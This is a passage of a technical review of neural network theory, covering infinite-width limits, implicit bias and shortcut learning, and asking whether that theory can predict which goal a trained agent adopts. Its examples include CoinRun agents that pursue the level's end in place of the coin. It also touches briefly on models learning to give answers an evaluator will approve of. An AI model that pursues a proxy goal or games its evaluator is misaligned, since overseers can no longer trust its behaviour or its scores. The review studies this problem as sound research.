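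In *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) explain why theory for deep feature learning lags behind kernel theory. Backpropagation reuses the weights of the forward pass, so features and gradients become correlated during training, even at infinite width. Yao et al. prove that the total effect of this correlation vanishes as depth grows in one type of residual network.

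### The same question for agents

In reinforcement learning, the objective is the average return, where the return is the total reward an agent collects, usually with later rewards counting for less. Policy gradient methods adjust the weights in the direction that raises this average fastest. The average return is not a convex function of the agent's policy, so the proofs for supervised learning do not carry over directly.

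For the lazy regime, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse an agent with two networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates future reward. Both have one hidden layer and the same starting weights. The agent uses natural policy gradients, which rescale each step according to how strongly the weights affect the policy. After T updates, the best policy so far falls short of the highest possible return by at most an amount of order 1/√T. The width must grow as T⁶, so halving the bound takes four times as many updates and 4,096 times the width. The agent must also spend enough of its training in the situations that an optimal agent would visit. *Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy* (2020) gives a similar guarantee for deep networks.

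Agazzi and Lu (2020), in *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks*, study the mean-field regime. To encourage exploration, they add a bonus for randomness, with strength τ, to the reward. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the expected return after that action. They prove that if training converges, it converges to this policy. The proof requires that the neurons together can approximate any function of situation and action, but it does not require convexity. In their experiments with 800 neurons, the gap to the best return shrank steadily, but at very different rates from run to run.

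In *Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized MDPs with Neural Network Approximation*, Kerimkulov, Leahy and colleagues (2022) point out that Agazzi and Lu do not show that training converges. Kerimkulov and colleagues obtain convergence by adding a penalty for moving the distribution of neurons away from a fixed prior. If the penalty is strong enough, training approaches a unique maximizer exponentially fast.

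More recent work has focused on policies that are linear in fixed features. *Convergence of an actor-critic gradient flow for entropy regularised MDPs* (Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch, 2025) proves convergence when the agent must also learn its estimates of future reward. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) proves an exponential rate of convergence for such policies. Because the features are fixed, these results are closer to the lazy regime than to the mean-field one.

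| Theorem | Objective | Hidden layers | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues (lazy) | Squared error | One | No parallel inputs; width of order n⁶ | Training loss falls to zero exponentially |
| Chizat and Bach (mean-field) | Any convex loss | One | Training converges; initial neurons spread widely | Global minimum |
| Chen, Yang and colleagues (muP) | Any differentiable loss | Any number | Training converges; smooth activation | No error left on the training examples |
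| Wang and colleagues (lazy) | Average return | One | Width of order T⁶; agent visits the relevant situations | Gap to the best return of order 1/√T |
| Agazzi and Lu (mean-field) | Return plus bonus for randomness | One | Training converges; initial neurons spread widely | Optimal policy for this objective |
| Kerimkulov and colleagues (mean-field) | Return minus penalty on the neurons | One | Strong enough penalty | Exponential convergence to a unique maximizer |

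### Why the best return does not identify a goal

If the coin in CoinRun is always at the end of the level during training, a policy that heads for the coin and a policy that heads for the end both earn the highest possible return. A theorem that guarantees this return therefore gives no reason to expect one policy over the other. The guarantee would also hold for a policy that jumped into the nearest pit whenever the coin was somewhere else.

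A model with two weights shows how little the guarantee can imply. Let c be +1 if the coin lies to the right and −1 if it lies to the left, and let d be the same for the end of the level. The agent's score for moving right is p × c + q × d, and it moves right if the score is positive. In training c and d are always 1, and the target score is 1, so the loss is

½ (p + q − 1)²

The loss is zero whenever p and q add up to 1. With p = 1 and q = 0 the agent seeks only the coin, and with p = 0 and q = 1 it seeks only the end. Gradient descent changes both weights at the same rate, so the error shrinks like exp(−2t) from any starting point and q − p never changes. When the coin lies to the left and the end to the right, the agent's score for moving right is q − p. Training therefore reaches a global minimum at a known rate, but the starting weights determine whether the agent chooses the coin or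 the end.

In a real network the coin and the end wall look different, so training usually does affect this choice. But the effect depends on which minimizer training reaches, and we can't learn that from a theorem about the value of the loss. Du and colleagues note that training only the incoming weights or only the outgoing weights can bring the loss to zero, but the two methods learn different functions.

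For lazy networks, the kernel regression formula gives the function that training reaches. Other theorems identify the minimizer directly. For example, *The Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2021) shows that gradient descent in a network with one hidden layer approaches a particular minimum-norm solution.

### When a convergence theorem would be enough

A convergence theorem can rule out a goal if the training levels distinguish it from the intended one. Suppose the coin is not at the end in a fraction α of the training levels, and an agent that always runs to the end loses C in return on each of those levels. Its average return is αC below the best possible, so training that reaches the exact maximum rules out this agent for any α above zero.

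After a finite amount of training, we can exclude this proxy only if the remaining gap is smaller than αC. For α = 2% and C = 1, the gap must be below 0.02. If the bound of Wang and colleagues were exactly 1/√T, this would take more than 2,500 updates, and T⁶ would already be about 2 × 10²⁰. With α at 1 in 100,000, it would take more than 10 billion updates. In practice, agents need far less than these worst-case figures suggest, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the informative levels become rare. It also excludes only this proxy, and others may agree with the coin on all the training levels.

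Bounds on test error have a similar limitation, since they cover new levels only if these come from the training distribution. We can extend such a bound to a new distribution if we know how much more common each kind of level becomes. Suppose levels with the coin moved make up 0.1% of training, and the agent fails on 0.05% of all levels. It could be failing on half of the levels with the coin moved, so its failure rate could be 50% if deployment contains only those levels. If levels with the coin moved never occur in training, the bound does not cover them. The condition that Wang and colleagues place on the situations an agent visits does not help, because it compares the trained agent with an optimal agent in the same environment, rather than comparing two environments.

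A theorem could also determine which goal the agent learns if the training objective had a unique maximizer. The bonus for randomness that Agazzi and Lu use makes the best policy unique in situations that occur in training. If two routes to the coin are equally good, for example, the best policy takes each with equal probability. But the objective doesn't determine what the agent does in situations that never occur in training.

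The maximizer found by Kerimkulov and colleagues is unique in a stronger sense. It is a distribution of neurons, and this determines the network's output on every input. At the maximum, the density of neurons with weights θ is proportional to

prior density at θ × exp((2/σ²) × V(θ))

where σ² sets the strength of the penalty and V(θ) is the rate at which the return, including any bonus for randomness, would rise if we added neurons at θ. In this setting, the agent's response to a moved coin does have a definite answer.

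The distribution of neurons that training converges to depends on the prior as well as the reward. If neurons that detect coins and neurons that detect walls are equally useful in training, the prior determines how many there are of each. The proof also requires a large enough penalty strength σ. A larger σ flattens the exponential factor and keeps the neurons closer to the prior, so the agent may have learned little. Convergence is easier to prove for supervised learning, because the loss is convex in the distribution of neurons, and Kerimkulov and colleagues cite a proof that any positive penalty is enough.

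Without a penalty, the global minimum is unlikely to be unique. Huang and Deng describe the global minima of networks with many spare weights as connected sets rather than isolated points. Some weight settings in such a set compute the same function, but others can compute functions that differ on new inputs, as in the model with p and q.

### Changing the objective instead of the width

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers new situations and does not depend on width. They change the training objective to minimax regret. A policy's regret on a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy earns. The goal is to find the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary chooses the levels.

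If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average return is provably within ε of the best possible under any distribution of levels from the same space. Because the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level and so has zero regret. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero therefore has regret of at most ε on every level, and on every mixture of levels. An agent that ignores the coin when it has been moved has a regret of about 1 on those levels, so the theorem excludes it, even if such levels would almost never have appeared in ordinary training.

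The guarantee depends on training finding such a policy. The convergence theorems above don't establish this, because they apply to a fixed objective, and here the adversary keeps changing the levels as the agent learns.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how well existing methods do in three grid worlds:

- A mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze, so it can learn to go to the corner.
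- The cheese usually lies on a dish, so the mouse can learn to go to the dish.
- The mouse collects keys to open chests. In most training levels keys are scarce, so it can learn to collect keys for their own sake.

They varied the share of levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy from 0.001% to 10%, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents followed the proxy until the share reached about 10% in the first and third worlds and 1% in the second. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

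One of the adversaries kept a collection of levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on them repeatedly. Another did the same but also made random edits to the levels. In the first world, both prevented the problem when the share was 1%. The editing adversary prevented it in all three worlds at every positive share tested, but only when a separate program calculated the exact best possible return on each level.

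Such a program is rarely available, so they also tried using the agent's highest return so far on a level as the estimate of the best possible return. With this estimate, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests. Chests are rare in that world's distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom earned a high return there by chance. This made the estimated regret too low, and the adversary passed over the levels that would have corrected the agent.

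The adversary also needs a way to reach distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, its edits could not create them, so it depended on finding a few in the training distribution. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could create such levels, the method could prevent the problem even if the original distribution contained none. They assume throughout that developers can train the agent in these levels once they find them, and that the reward there is correct.

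## Which of several equally rewarded cues a network follows

Width theory comes closest to predicting goals in some theorems about simple networks, which identify which of several zero-loss solutions training finds. In these networks, gradient descent converges to the solution that is smallest by a certain measure, and the measure depends on whether the network is lazy or learns features. The same data can therefore produce opposite behaviour in the two regimes.

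### Two measures of size

A lazy network is linear in its weights, so gradient descent ends at the zero-loss solution nearest to the starting weights. If the network's output starts at zero, this solution is the function with the smallest kernel norm among those that fit the data. The square of this norm is the sum of the function's squared components along the kernel's eigenvectors, each divided by the corresponding eigenvalue.

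Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a model simple enough to solve everywhere between the lazy and rich extremes. Its output is linear in the inputs, but each coefficient is a difference of two squares:

f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + β_dx_d, where βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

Every u and v starts at the same value a, so the initial output is zero. If training with very small steps fits the data exactly, it reaches the coefficients that, among all those that fit, minimize

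a² × Σᵢ q(βᵢ/a²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z × arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, and for large z it grows like |z| log|z|. When a is large, training therefore finds the lazy solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. As a approaches zero, training instead minimizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

Minimizing the sum of squared coefficients spreads weight across equal inputs. If two inputs both equal 1 and the output has to be 1, coefficients of ½ and ½ have a sum of squares of 0.5, while coefficients of 1 and 0 have a sum of squares of 1. The sums of absolute values are equal, so if one input is even slightly larger than the other, minimizing the sum of absolute values puts all the weight on the larger input, which is called a sparse solution. When only a few of d inputs matter, the sparse solution needs a number of examples that grows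 with log d, whereas the lazy solution needs about d.

### Six cues that always agree

The example below applies this model to a choice between cues. It is a toy calculation made for this text, not a published result.

Every training input contains six cues, and all six always agree with a target of +1 or −1. One cue is salient, with strength 2, and the other five are weak, with strength 1 each. A cue of strength s contributes c = s(u² − v²) to the output, with the sign that the cue has on that input. Under squared error, u grows at a rate of 2su times the remaining error, and v shrinks in the same way. If R is the error accumulated over training, then u = a × exp(2sR) and v = a × exp(−2sR), so

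c = s × 2a² sinh(4sR)

where sinh(z) is (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2. Training ends when the six contributions add up to 1.

If a is large, R stays small and sinh(4sR) is close to 4sR, so each cue's contribution is proportional to s². The salient cue supplies 4/9 of the output and the weak cues together supply 5/9. On a test input where the salient cue is positive and the weak cues are negative, the output is 4/9 − 5/9 ≈ −0.11, so the network follows the weak cues.

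If a is 0.01, the weights have to grow a lot before they fit the data, and those of the salient cue grow with twice the exponent. The salient cue's share is then 0.965 and the other cue's is 0.035, so the output on the conflicting input is +0.93 and the network follows the salient cue. The training data and the final training loss are the same as before.

| Starting value a | Salient cue's share | Output when the cues conflict |
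|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | −0.11 |
| 0.258 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | +0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.965 | +0.93 |

A second model of Woodworth and colleagues includes width by giving each input k neurons, with random starting weights of typical size α. For large k, it behaves like the first model with a = α√(k/2). If α stays at 0.01 as the network widens, a is 0.1 at k = 200 and the network follows the salient cue. At k = 20,000, a is 1 and the network follows the weak cues. The preference reverses at k ≈ 1,330. If α instead shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, a stays constant and the preference does not depend on width.

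The relative sizes of the starting weights also matter, but mainly in the lazy regime. If the weights for the weak cues start three times as large as those for the salient cue, the salient cue's share falls from 44% to 8% in the lazy limit. If the weights start at 0.01 for the salient cue and 0.03 for the weak cues, the salient cue's share is still 73%. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the relative sizes stop mattering as the starting weights approach zero.

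That limit can be very hard to reach. For the salient cue to supply 95% of the output, a has to be about 0.015 when the cue's strength is 2, but about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ when it is 1.1. In two-layer models like this one, the starting weights may have to be exponentially small, although Woodworth and colleagues show that deeper versions approach the sparse solution much sooner as the starting weights shrink. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard starting weights put the network right at the edge of the lazy regime. A real network may therefore lie in the middle of the table, where neither limit gives the right answer.

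### Classifiers and margins

Classifiers usually minimize the cross-entropy loss, which for labels y of ±1 is log(1 + exp(−y × f(x))). The loss approaches zero as the network becomes more confident but never reaches it, so the weights keep growing and only their direction can converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin solution, which makes the least confident correct answer as confident as possible for a given size of weights. The approach is extremely slow, logarithmic in the loss.

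Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, extended this to infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. If training changes only the output layer, the network approaches the largest margin for a given kernel norm. If training changes both layers and the output is divided by N, the variation norm replaces the kernel norm. A function's variation norm is the smallest sum of absolute outgoing weights with which neurons of unit size can produce it.

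A function that relies on rare features has a large kernel norm, as with Sernau's frozen layer, but its variation norm doesn't depend on how rare they are. The theorem assumes that training converges in a suitable sense and doesn't estimate how long this takes. It also requires a smoother activation than the ReLU, although the paper's experiments with ReLU networks agreed with the theorem.

With a loss of this kind, training that starts out lazy eventually reaches the rich solution, however large the starting weights are, according to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020). In the six-cue example, the salient cue's contribution divided by the combined contribution of the weak cues is 0.8 × cosh(4R), where cosh(z) is (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ)/2, and R now keeps growing. With a = 1, the weak cues together contribute more until the output on the training examples reaches 15, when the loss is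 about 3 × 10⁻⁷. After that, the salient cue contributes more. Reaching an output of 15 takes several hundred thousand times as long as reaching an output of 1, so hardly anyone would train for long enough to see the reversal. Still, the example shows that a network's preference can keep changing after its loss curve looks flat.

### How one cue starves the others

Cross-entropy also makes cues compete during training. The gradient from each example contains the factor 1/(1 + exp(y × f(x))), which is 0.5 when the output is zero and 0.007 when the network answers correctly with y × f(x) = 5. Once one cue produces confident correct answers, little gradient remains for learning the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation and described how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

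Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) prove in *Gradient Starvation* that, for lazy networks trained with cross-entropy and weight decay, strengthening the stronger of two features lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one when the two partly overlap in the examples that contain them. A similar competition occurs under squared error in the lazy six-cue model. If the salient cue's strength rises from 2 to 3, the weak cues' joint share falls from 5/9 to 5/14, which leaves the salient cue with the larger share. Many weak cues can therefore outweigh one strong cue in lazy training, but only if the strong cue is not too strong.

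In a small demonstration, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons to separate two curved groups of points. It learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the groups by a narrow margin, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer made no difference. Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the square of the output did help. They call this penalty spectral decoupling. It discourages extreme confidence, which leaves some gradient for learning other features.

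They also tested spectral decoupling on coloured images of handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into low and high. Colour matched the label in 90% of one half of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. A network with ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test, and one trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0%. When they erased the digits and left only the colour, the first two networks still classified the images by colour, so spectral decoupling had made the network use shape as well as colour.

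This experiment is weaker evidence of a bias than it looks, because colour was the better cue in training. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicted about 85% in training. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned their method on the test environment, as is usual for this task, and say that such tuning would not be possible in general.

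Their experiment with photographs of celebrities comes closer to a real choice between cues. Networks were trained to recognize blond hair on images of which only 0.85% showed blond men. With ordinary training, accuracy was 94.6% overall but 40.4% on the worst group. With a variant of spectral decoupling, it was 91.6% overall and 83.2% on the worst group. The ordinary network had evidently come to depend on gender, even though gender was an imperfect guide to hair colour in these images.

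### Strength in real networks

In the toy model, the cues' strengths are set by hand. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied what makes a cue strong in practice. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. A shortcut is a feature that is more available but less predictive than the core feature.

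In one experiment, each input consisted of 100 numbers and contained two features, a core feature and a shortcut, each multiplied by an adjustable factor. The core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time. When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one with the larger factor, and a large enough factor made them rely more on a less predictive feature. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as large as the core feature, the bias towards it grew with the depth of the network.

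Linear networks showed little bias, even though the six-cue model is linear and has a strong one. This is probably because the two features in these experiments sometimes disagreed. With 3,200 examples and 100 input dimensions, the data nearly determine the best linear classifier, so the measures of size have little effect on which classifier the network learns. The measures of size matter most when cues never conflict in training, as with the coin and the end wall.

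Hermann and colleagues also prove, for a wide lazy ReLU network and using several approximations, that the more available of two equally predictive features always has more influence. This bias could be small, however, because the difference shows up only in the ninth derivative of their measure of sensitivity.

With images, they found that a cue's size on the screen contributes to its availability. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. It relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. This fits what happened in CoinRun, where the wall at the end of a level covers more of the screen than the coin does. But the wall and the coin differ in many other ways, and this explanation was proposed after the result was known.

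Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, connect availability to the kernel. They study a linear network trained with squared error on examples that form clusters. If the centres of the clusters are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, the weight that the trained network gives to the direction of a cluster's centre is

π/(σ² + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that one cluster, in which the shortcut works, contains 47.5% of the examples and another, in which it fails, contains 2.5%. With a variance of 0.5, their weights are 0.49 and 0.05. With a variance of 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.96. A few counterexamples can thus count almost as much as the majority if the examples in each cluster are nearly identical, but they count for little if the examples vary. Because this happens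 under squared error, the margins that cross-entropy favours cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning.

Lim and colleagues then measured the tangent kernel of a pretrained ResNet-18 during training on two sets of photographs. In both, the labels the network ended up following aligned better with the kernel's top eigenvectors than the true labels did. The kernel therefore contains relevant information, but they identified the labels the network followed by inspecting its test predictions rather than predicting them in advance. They also report that this alignment measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

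### A single cue in both regimes

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) shows that the pattern suggested by the six-cue example, in which lazy networks combine many cues and rich networks pick one, is not a general rule. In the paper's main theorem, a simple threshold on one input separates the two classes. Any number of other inputs can also separate them, but only with a more complicated rule, such as whether the value is far from zero. If training converges, an infinitely wide rich network depends on the first input alone.

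They prove something similar for lazy networks on one special dataset. The first input is γ for one class and −γ for the other. Each of the remaining inputs is randomly +1 or −1 for the first class and 0 for the second. When there are enough of these inputs, and γ is at least 7 but small compared with the square root of their number, the network's answers depend only on the first input, even though the others are far more numerous. So many weak cues can outweigh a strong one in a lazy network only if its kernel can make good use of them.

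To test this on photographs, Morwani and colleagues trained a small network with 100 hidden neurons on 2,048 features from a pretrained network. They then made artificial inputs by taking a few directions in feature space from one image and everything else from another. On a task with two classes, one direction was enough to determine most predictions. The rich network gave the label of the image that supplied this direction 89.9% of the time, and the lazy network 90.1%, compared with about 93% accuracy on ordinary images. With ten classes, the rich network gave the label of the image that supplied the directions 75.9% of the time when 10 were taken, while the lazy network did so only 68.3% of the time even with 15.

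The directions that the first network did not use also contained usable information. A second network trained only on those directions still reached high accuracy, and its mistakes were noticeably different from the first network's.

Step size and the training objective can also change which cue a network follows, so a prediction based only on width and starting weights would miss their effects. The theorems about norms assume very small steps, but *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large steps make networks less dependent on misleading cues. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier fits most examples with the shortcut and then memorizes the exceptions. Classifiers that learn what the inputs for each label look like, instead of only predicting the label,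 avoid this.

### Errors under a changed distribution

For lazy networks, the kernel regression formula gives an output for every input, including kinds of input that were absent from training. In 2021, Abdulkadir Canatar, Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan used methods from statistical physics to calculate the average error of kernel regression when the test inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs. This error depends on how the kernel's eigenfunctions overlap under the new distribution. Functions that are uncorrelated on the training inputs can be correlated on the test inputs, so errors that were harmless in training can add up. The change in distribution can also lower the error.

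This is the kind of calculation a theory of goals needs, but an average error can be a poor guide to behaviour. Suppose the salient cue conflicts with the weak ones in 10% of the lazy six-cue network's test inputs. The network's output on those inputs is −0.11. If the designers wanted it to follow the salient cue, the output should be +1, and the average squared error over all inputs is 0.12. If they wanted it to follow the weak cues, the output should be −1, and the average is 0.08. The two errors are similar, yet the network makes the wrong choice on every conflicting input in the first case and the right choice on every one in the second. The calculation also requires someone to specify the new distribution, which means knowing in advance which cues might conflict.

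### Which features come first

Real cues are often combinations of simpler features, and the order in which a network learns the parts can determine whether it learns the combination at all. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz studied this in 2022 and 2023 for targets that depend on a few of d independent random signs. An example is

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Such a function is called a staircase because each term adds only one new input to those before it. A network that learns features can learn it one term at a time. It first finds x₁, which correlates with the target on its own, and this makes x₂ and then x₃ easier to detect. The target x₁x₂x₃ offers no such starting point, because no single input or pair of inputs gives any information about it.

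The leap complexity of a target is the largest number of new inputs that must be added at once when its terms are learned in the most favourable order. It is 1 for the staircase and 3 for the single product. Abbe and colleagues argue that a two-layer network trained on one fresh example per update needs about d² examples if the leap is 1 or 2, and about dᴸ if the leap L is larger. For d = 100, this is 10,000 examples for the staircase and a million for the product, up to constants and logarithms. They prove versions of this for restricted targets and training procedures, but the general statement is a conjecture. Lazy networks can't use the staircase's simpler terms to learn the later ones. They need about d³ examples for both targets, because each contains a product of three inputs.

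Which goal a network learns depends on whether the parts of a complicated cue are useful separately. Suppose an agent should collect a coin only if a door is open and a light is green. If each condition alone makes a reward somewhat more likely, the network can learn them one after the other. If only the full combination matters, the network will almost certainly first learn a simpler cue that agrees with it. Learning the simpler cue then removes the error from which the network would have learned the combination. The theorems of Abbe and colleagues do not cover this last step, because their inputs are independent and so contain no cues that always agree. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) addresses that situation for a task based on the XOR function, which is a product of two signs.

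### From a cue to a goal

Testing which cue a network follows is much like testing which goal it has learned. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines one feature as a shortcut relative to another by how a model performs on samples where the two conflict. Moving the coin in CoinRun creates such samples.

A network that follows the wrong cue often loses its competence as well, whereas goal misgeneralization requires the model to stay competent. Pezeshki and colleagues describe a thought experiment from earlier work in which a network studies a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. The network can learn to play chess or to follow the arrows, which is easier. If it learns to follow the arrows, it cannot play at all without them, so it has no misdirected goal in chess. The CoinRun agent could still jump over obstacles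 after the coin was moved, because every training level required that skill and no shortcut replaced it. A theory of cues would have to explain both why the agent learned to avoid obstacles and why it hardly learned to look for the coin.

Following the strongest cue is not always a mistake, because the mathematics allows that cue to be the intended one. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, the rich networks were the ones that learned the intended concept. Whether feature learning makes a bad goal more likely depends on whether the cue for the intended goal is the stronger one for a given network.

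Nobody has measured those strengths for the goals that worry safety researchers. We can count the pixels of a coin, but we have no comparable measure for "give the correct answer" and "give the answer the evaluator will approve of". Pretraining also affects the strengths, which may be why the larger models of Mishra and colleagues mostly kept solving the problems instead of choosing option A. Their experiment did not measure how available either strategy was, however.

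An early preference for one cue can also reinforce itself, because an agent's behaviour affects which screens it sees. An agent that starts out running right soon sees mostly screens from the right-hand part of the level. Even if some training levels had a coin on the left, the agent would seldom reach one and so would rarely receive the reward that could teach it to turn around.

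## How closely large models resemble their infinite-width limits

Calculations like the one for the six cues apply to a real model only if the model behaves like one of the limits. Researchers check this by comparing a finite network with its own tangent kernel, or by training one architecture at several widths and seeing whether its behaviour converges as width grows.

### Networks against their own kernels

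In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues made the first kind of comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Fully connected networks with three layers of 2,048 neurons classified test images less accurately than their kernel. Averaging the outputs of many such networks closed the gap, so most of it came from random variation in their starting weights. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, beat their kernels if the networks averaged their features over the whole image before classifying it.

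These comparisons used a small learning rate. Larger learning rates and weight decay, both common in practice, can make even wide networks behave differently from their corresponding kernels, and they usually improved accuracy.

To study when the kernel changes, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained a small image classifier normally for a while, froze its tangent kernel, and finished the training with the frozen kernel. After three or four passes through the data, the kernel outperformed the initial one by a factor of three. A kernel taken 15% to 45% of the way through training did as well as the fully trained network. So a kernel can describe such a network, but this one was shaped by the data, and the kernel view needs a kernel that is available before training.

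The disadvantage of the initial kernel also grows with the amount of data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses and found that its test error fell as a power of the number of examples. The exponent was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for its infinite-width kernel, and 0.185 for the finite network's kernel at its starting weights. At these rates, a hundred times as much data would reduce the network's error by a factor of about 4.1 and the infinite kernel's by only 2.7. A kernel can therefore approximate the network's performance adequately on a small dataset but poorly on a large one.

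Vyas and colleagues used the scaling rule that leads to lazy training, so the network must eventually match its kernel as it gets wider. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first lowered its error, then raised it toward the kernel's. They point out that the equivalence requires a width much larger than the number of training examples, whereas in nearly all practical cases the width is much smaller.

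According to *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021), the alignment between a task and the kernel at initialization is a good measure of how hard the task will be for the real network, relative to other tasks. Alignment on the training data can't rank two goals that call for the same actions throughout training, because both goals give that data the same labels and so have exactly the same alignment.

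### Networks of increasing width

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, ran the corresponding test for limits with feature learning. They trained networks under muP, mostly without repeating data. Since nobody can train an infinite network directly, they used the widest one as a stand-in and checked that the differences between successive widths kept shrinking. The width at which the loss curves came together depended on the task:

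| Data | Network | Width needed | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, five million synthetic images | Image classifier | 128 | One pass |
| ImageNet, a large collection of photographs | Image classifier | About 512 | Four passes |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | Transformer | About 4,000 | One pass |

As width grew, not only the loss but also the score that a network gave to the right answer for an individual test image or missing word approached that of the widest network. The attention matrices in transformers, which record how much each word draws on the others, also approached those of the widest network. In the image classifiers, the inputs to the neurons in a late layer followed a bell curve before training. Training changed the distribution to a different shape, which was nearly the same at every large width. In a lazy limit, it would have stayed a bell curve.

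This is strong evidence for the feature-learning view, but on ImageNet and text the agreement did not last. Networks of all widths performed alike at first, and then the narrower ones did worse. The longer the training, the wider a network had to be to keep up. Wikitext-103 has only about 100 million words, while developers train large language models on trillions. A model can therefore be several times wider than 4,000 and still be far from its limit by the end of training. Vyas and colleagues caution that their results hold for a fixed training time, not for training that gets longer as models get wider.

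Some of the deviation is random variation from the starting weights. This variation shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and averaging over many networks removes it. But averages of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide network, so narrow networks also differ systematically from the infinite one. In the 2023 experiments on a simple lazy network, this difference came from the kernel's eigenvectors. The eigenvalues hardly depended on width, but in narrower networks more of the target lay along eigenvectors that training fits slowly.

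Late in training, the measured losses approached a constant as a power of 1/N, where N is the width, but the exponent depended on the task and was clearly different from 1. The standard expansion around the infinite-width limit gives a correction proportional to 1/N, so adding that term to an infinite-width prediction would not match these losses.

When the networks trained repeatedly on the same 200,000 images, their training losses no longer converged, even at large widths, although their test performance did. When they trained, also repeatedly, on 50,000 images, half of them wrongly labelled, some averaged groups of narrow networks outperformed averaged groups of wide ones.

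### Learning rates that carry over

Hayou (2025) notes in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* that Greg Yang and colleagues used μP to transfer learning rates from small models to language models on the scale of GPT-3, but that other groups have had mixed results with language models and image generators.

Hayou proves that this transfer works for deep networks without nonlinearities. After one training step, such a network's output is a polynomial in the learning rate η. Under muP, every term beyond the first power of η vanishes as the width grows. With a single training example (x, y) and L trained layers, the output approaches

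η × L × K × y

where K is the average of the squared entries of x. The output equals y when η = 1/(LK), so with ten layers and K = 1 the best learning rate is 0.1 at any large width. Finite networks deviate from this by about 1/√N. Under the default scaling rule, the best learning rate goes to zero instead.

A narrow and a wide network can have the same best learning rate and still learn different functions. In the earlier model with one weight for the coin and one for the end of the level, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − 2η. The best learning rate is therefore ½ from any starting point, but the starting weights still determine whether the agent follows the coin or the end of the level.

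Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, found something similar in real transformers. They split the fall in loss at each training step among directions in each layer's weights and ranked the directions by their contribution. In small transformers with widths up to 2,048, the top 60 directions accounted for most of the improvement and contributed nearly the same amount at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider networks, especially late in training. Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that the top directions determine the best learning rate and the remaining ones account for the benefit of width.

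The learning rate tuned at width 128 was essentially optimal at width 2,048, but the loss was still improving with width. The remaining gap shrank as about 1/N^0.52, where N is the width, so halving it takes nearly four times the width. A learning rate can therefore transfer very well between networks that have learned noticeably different things.

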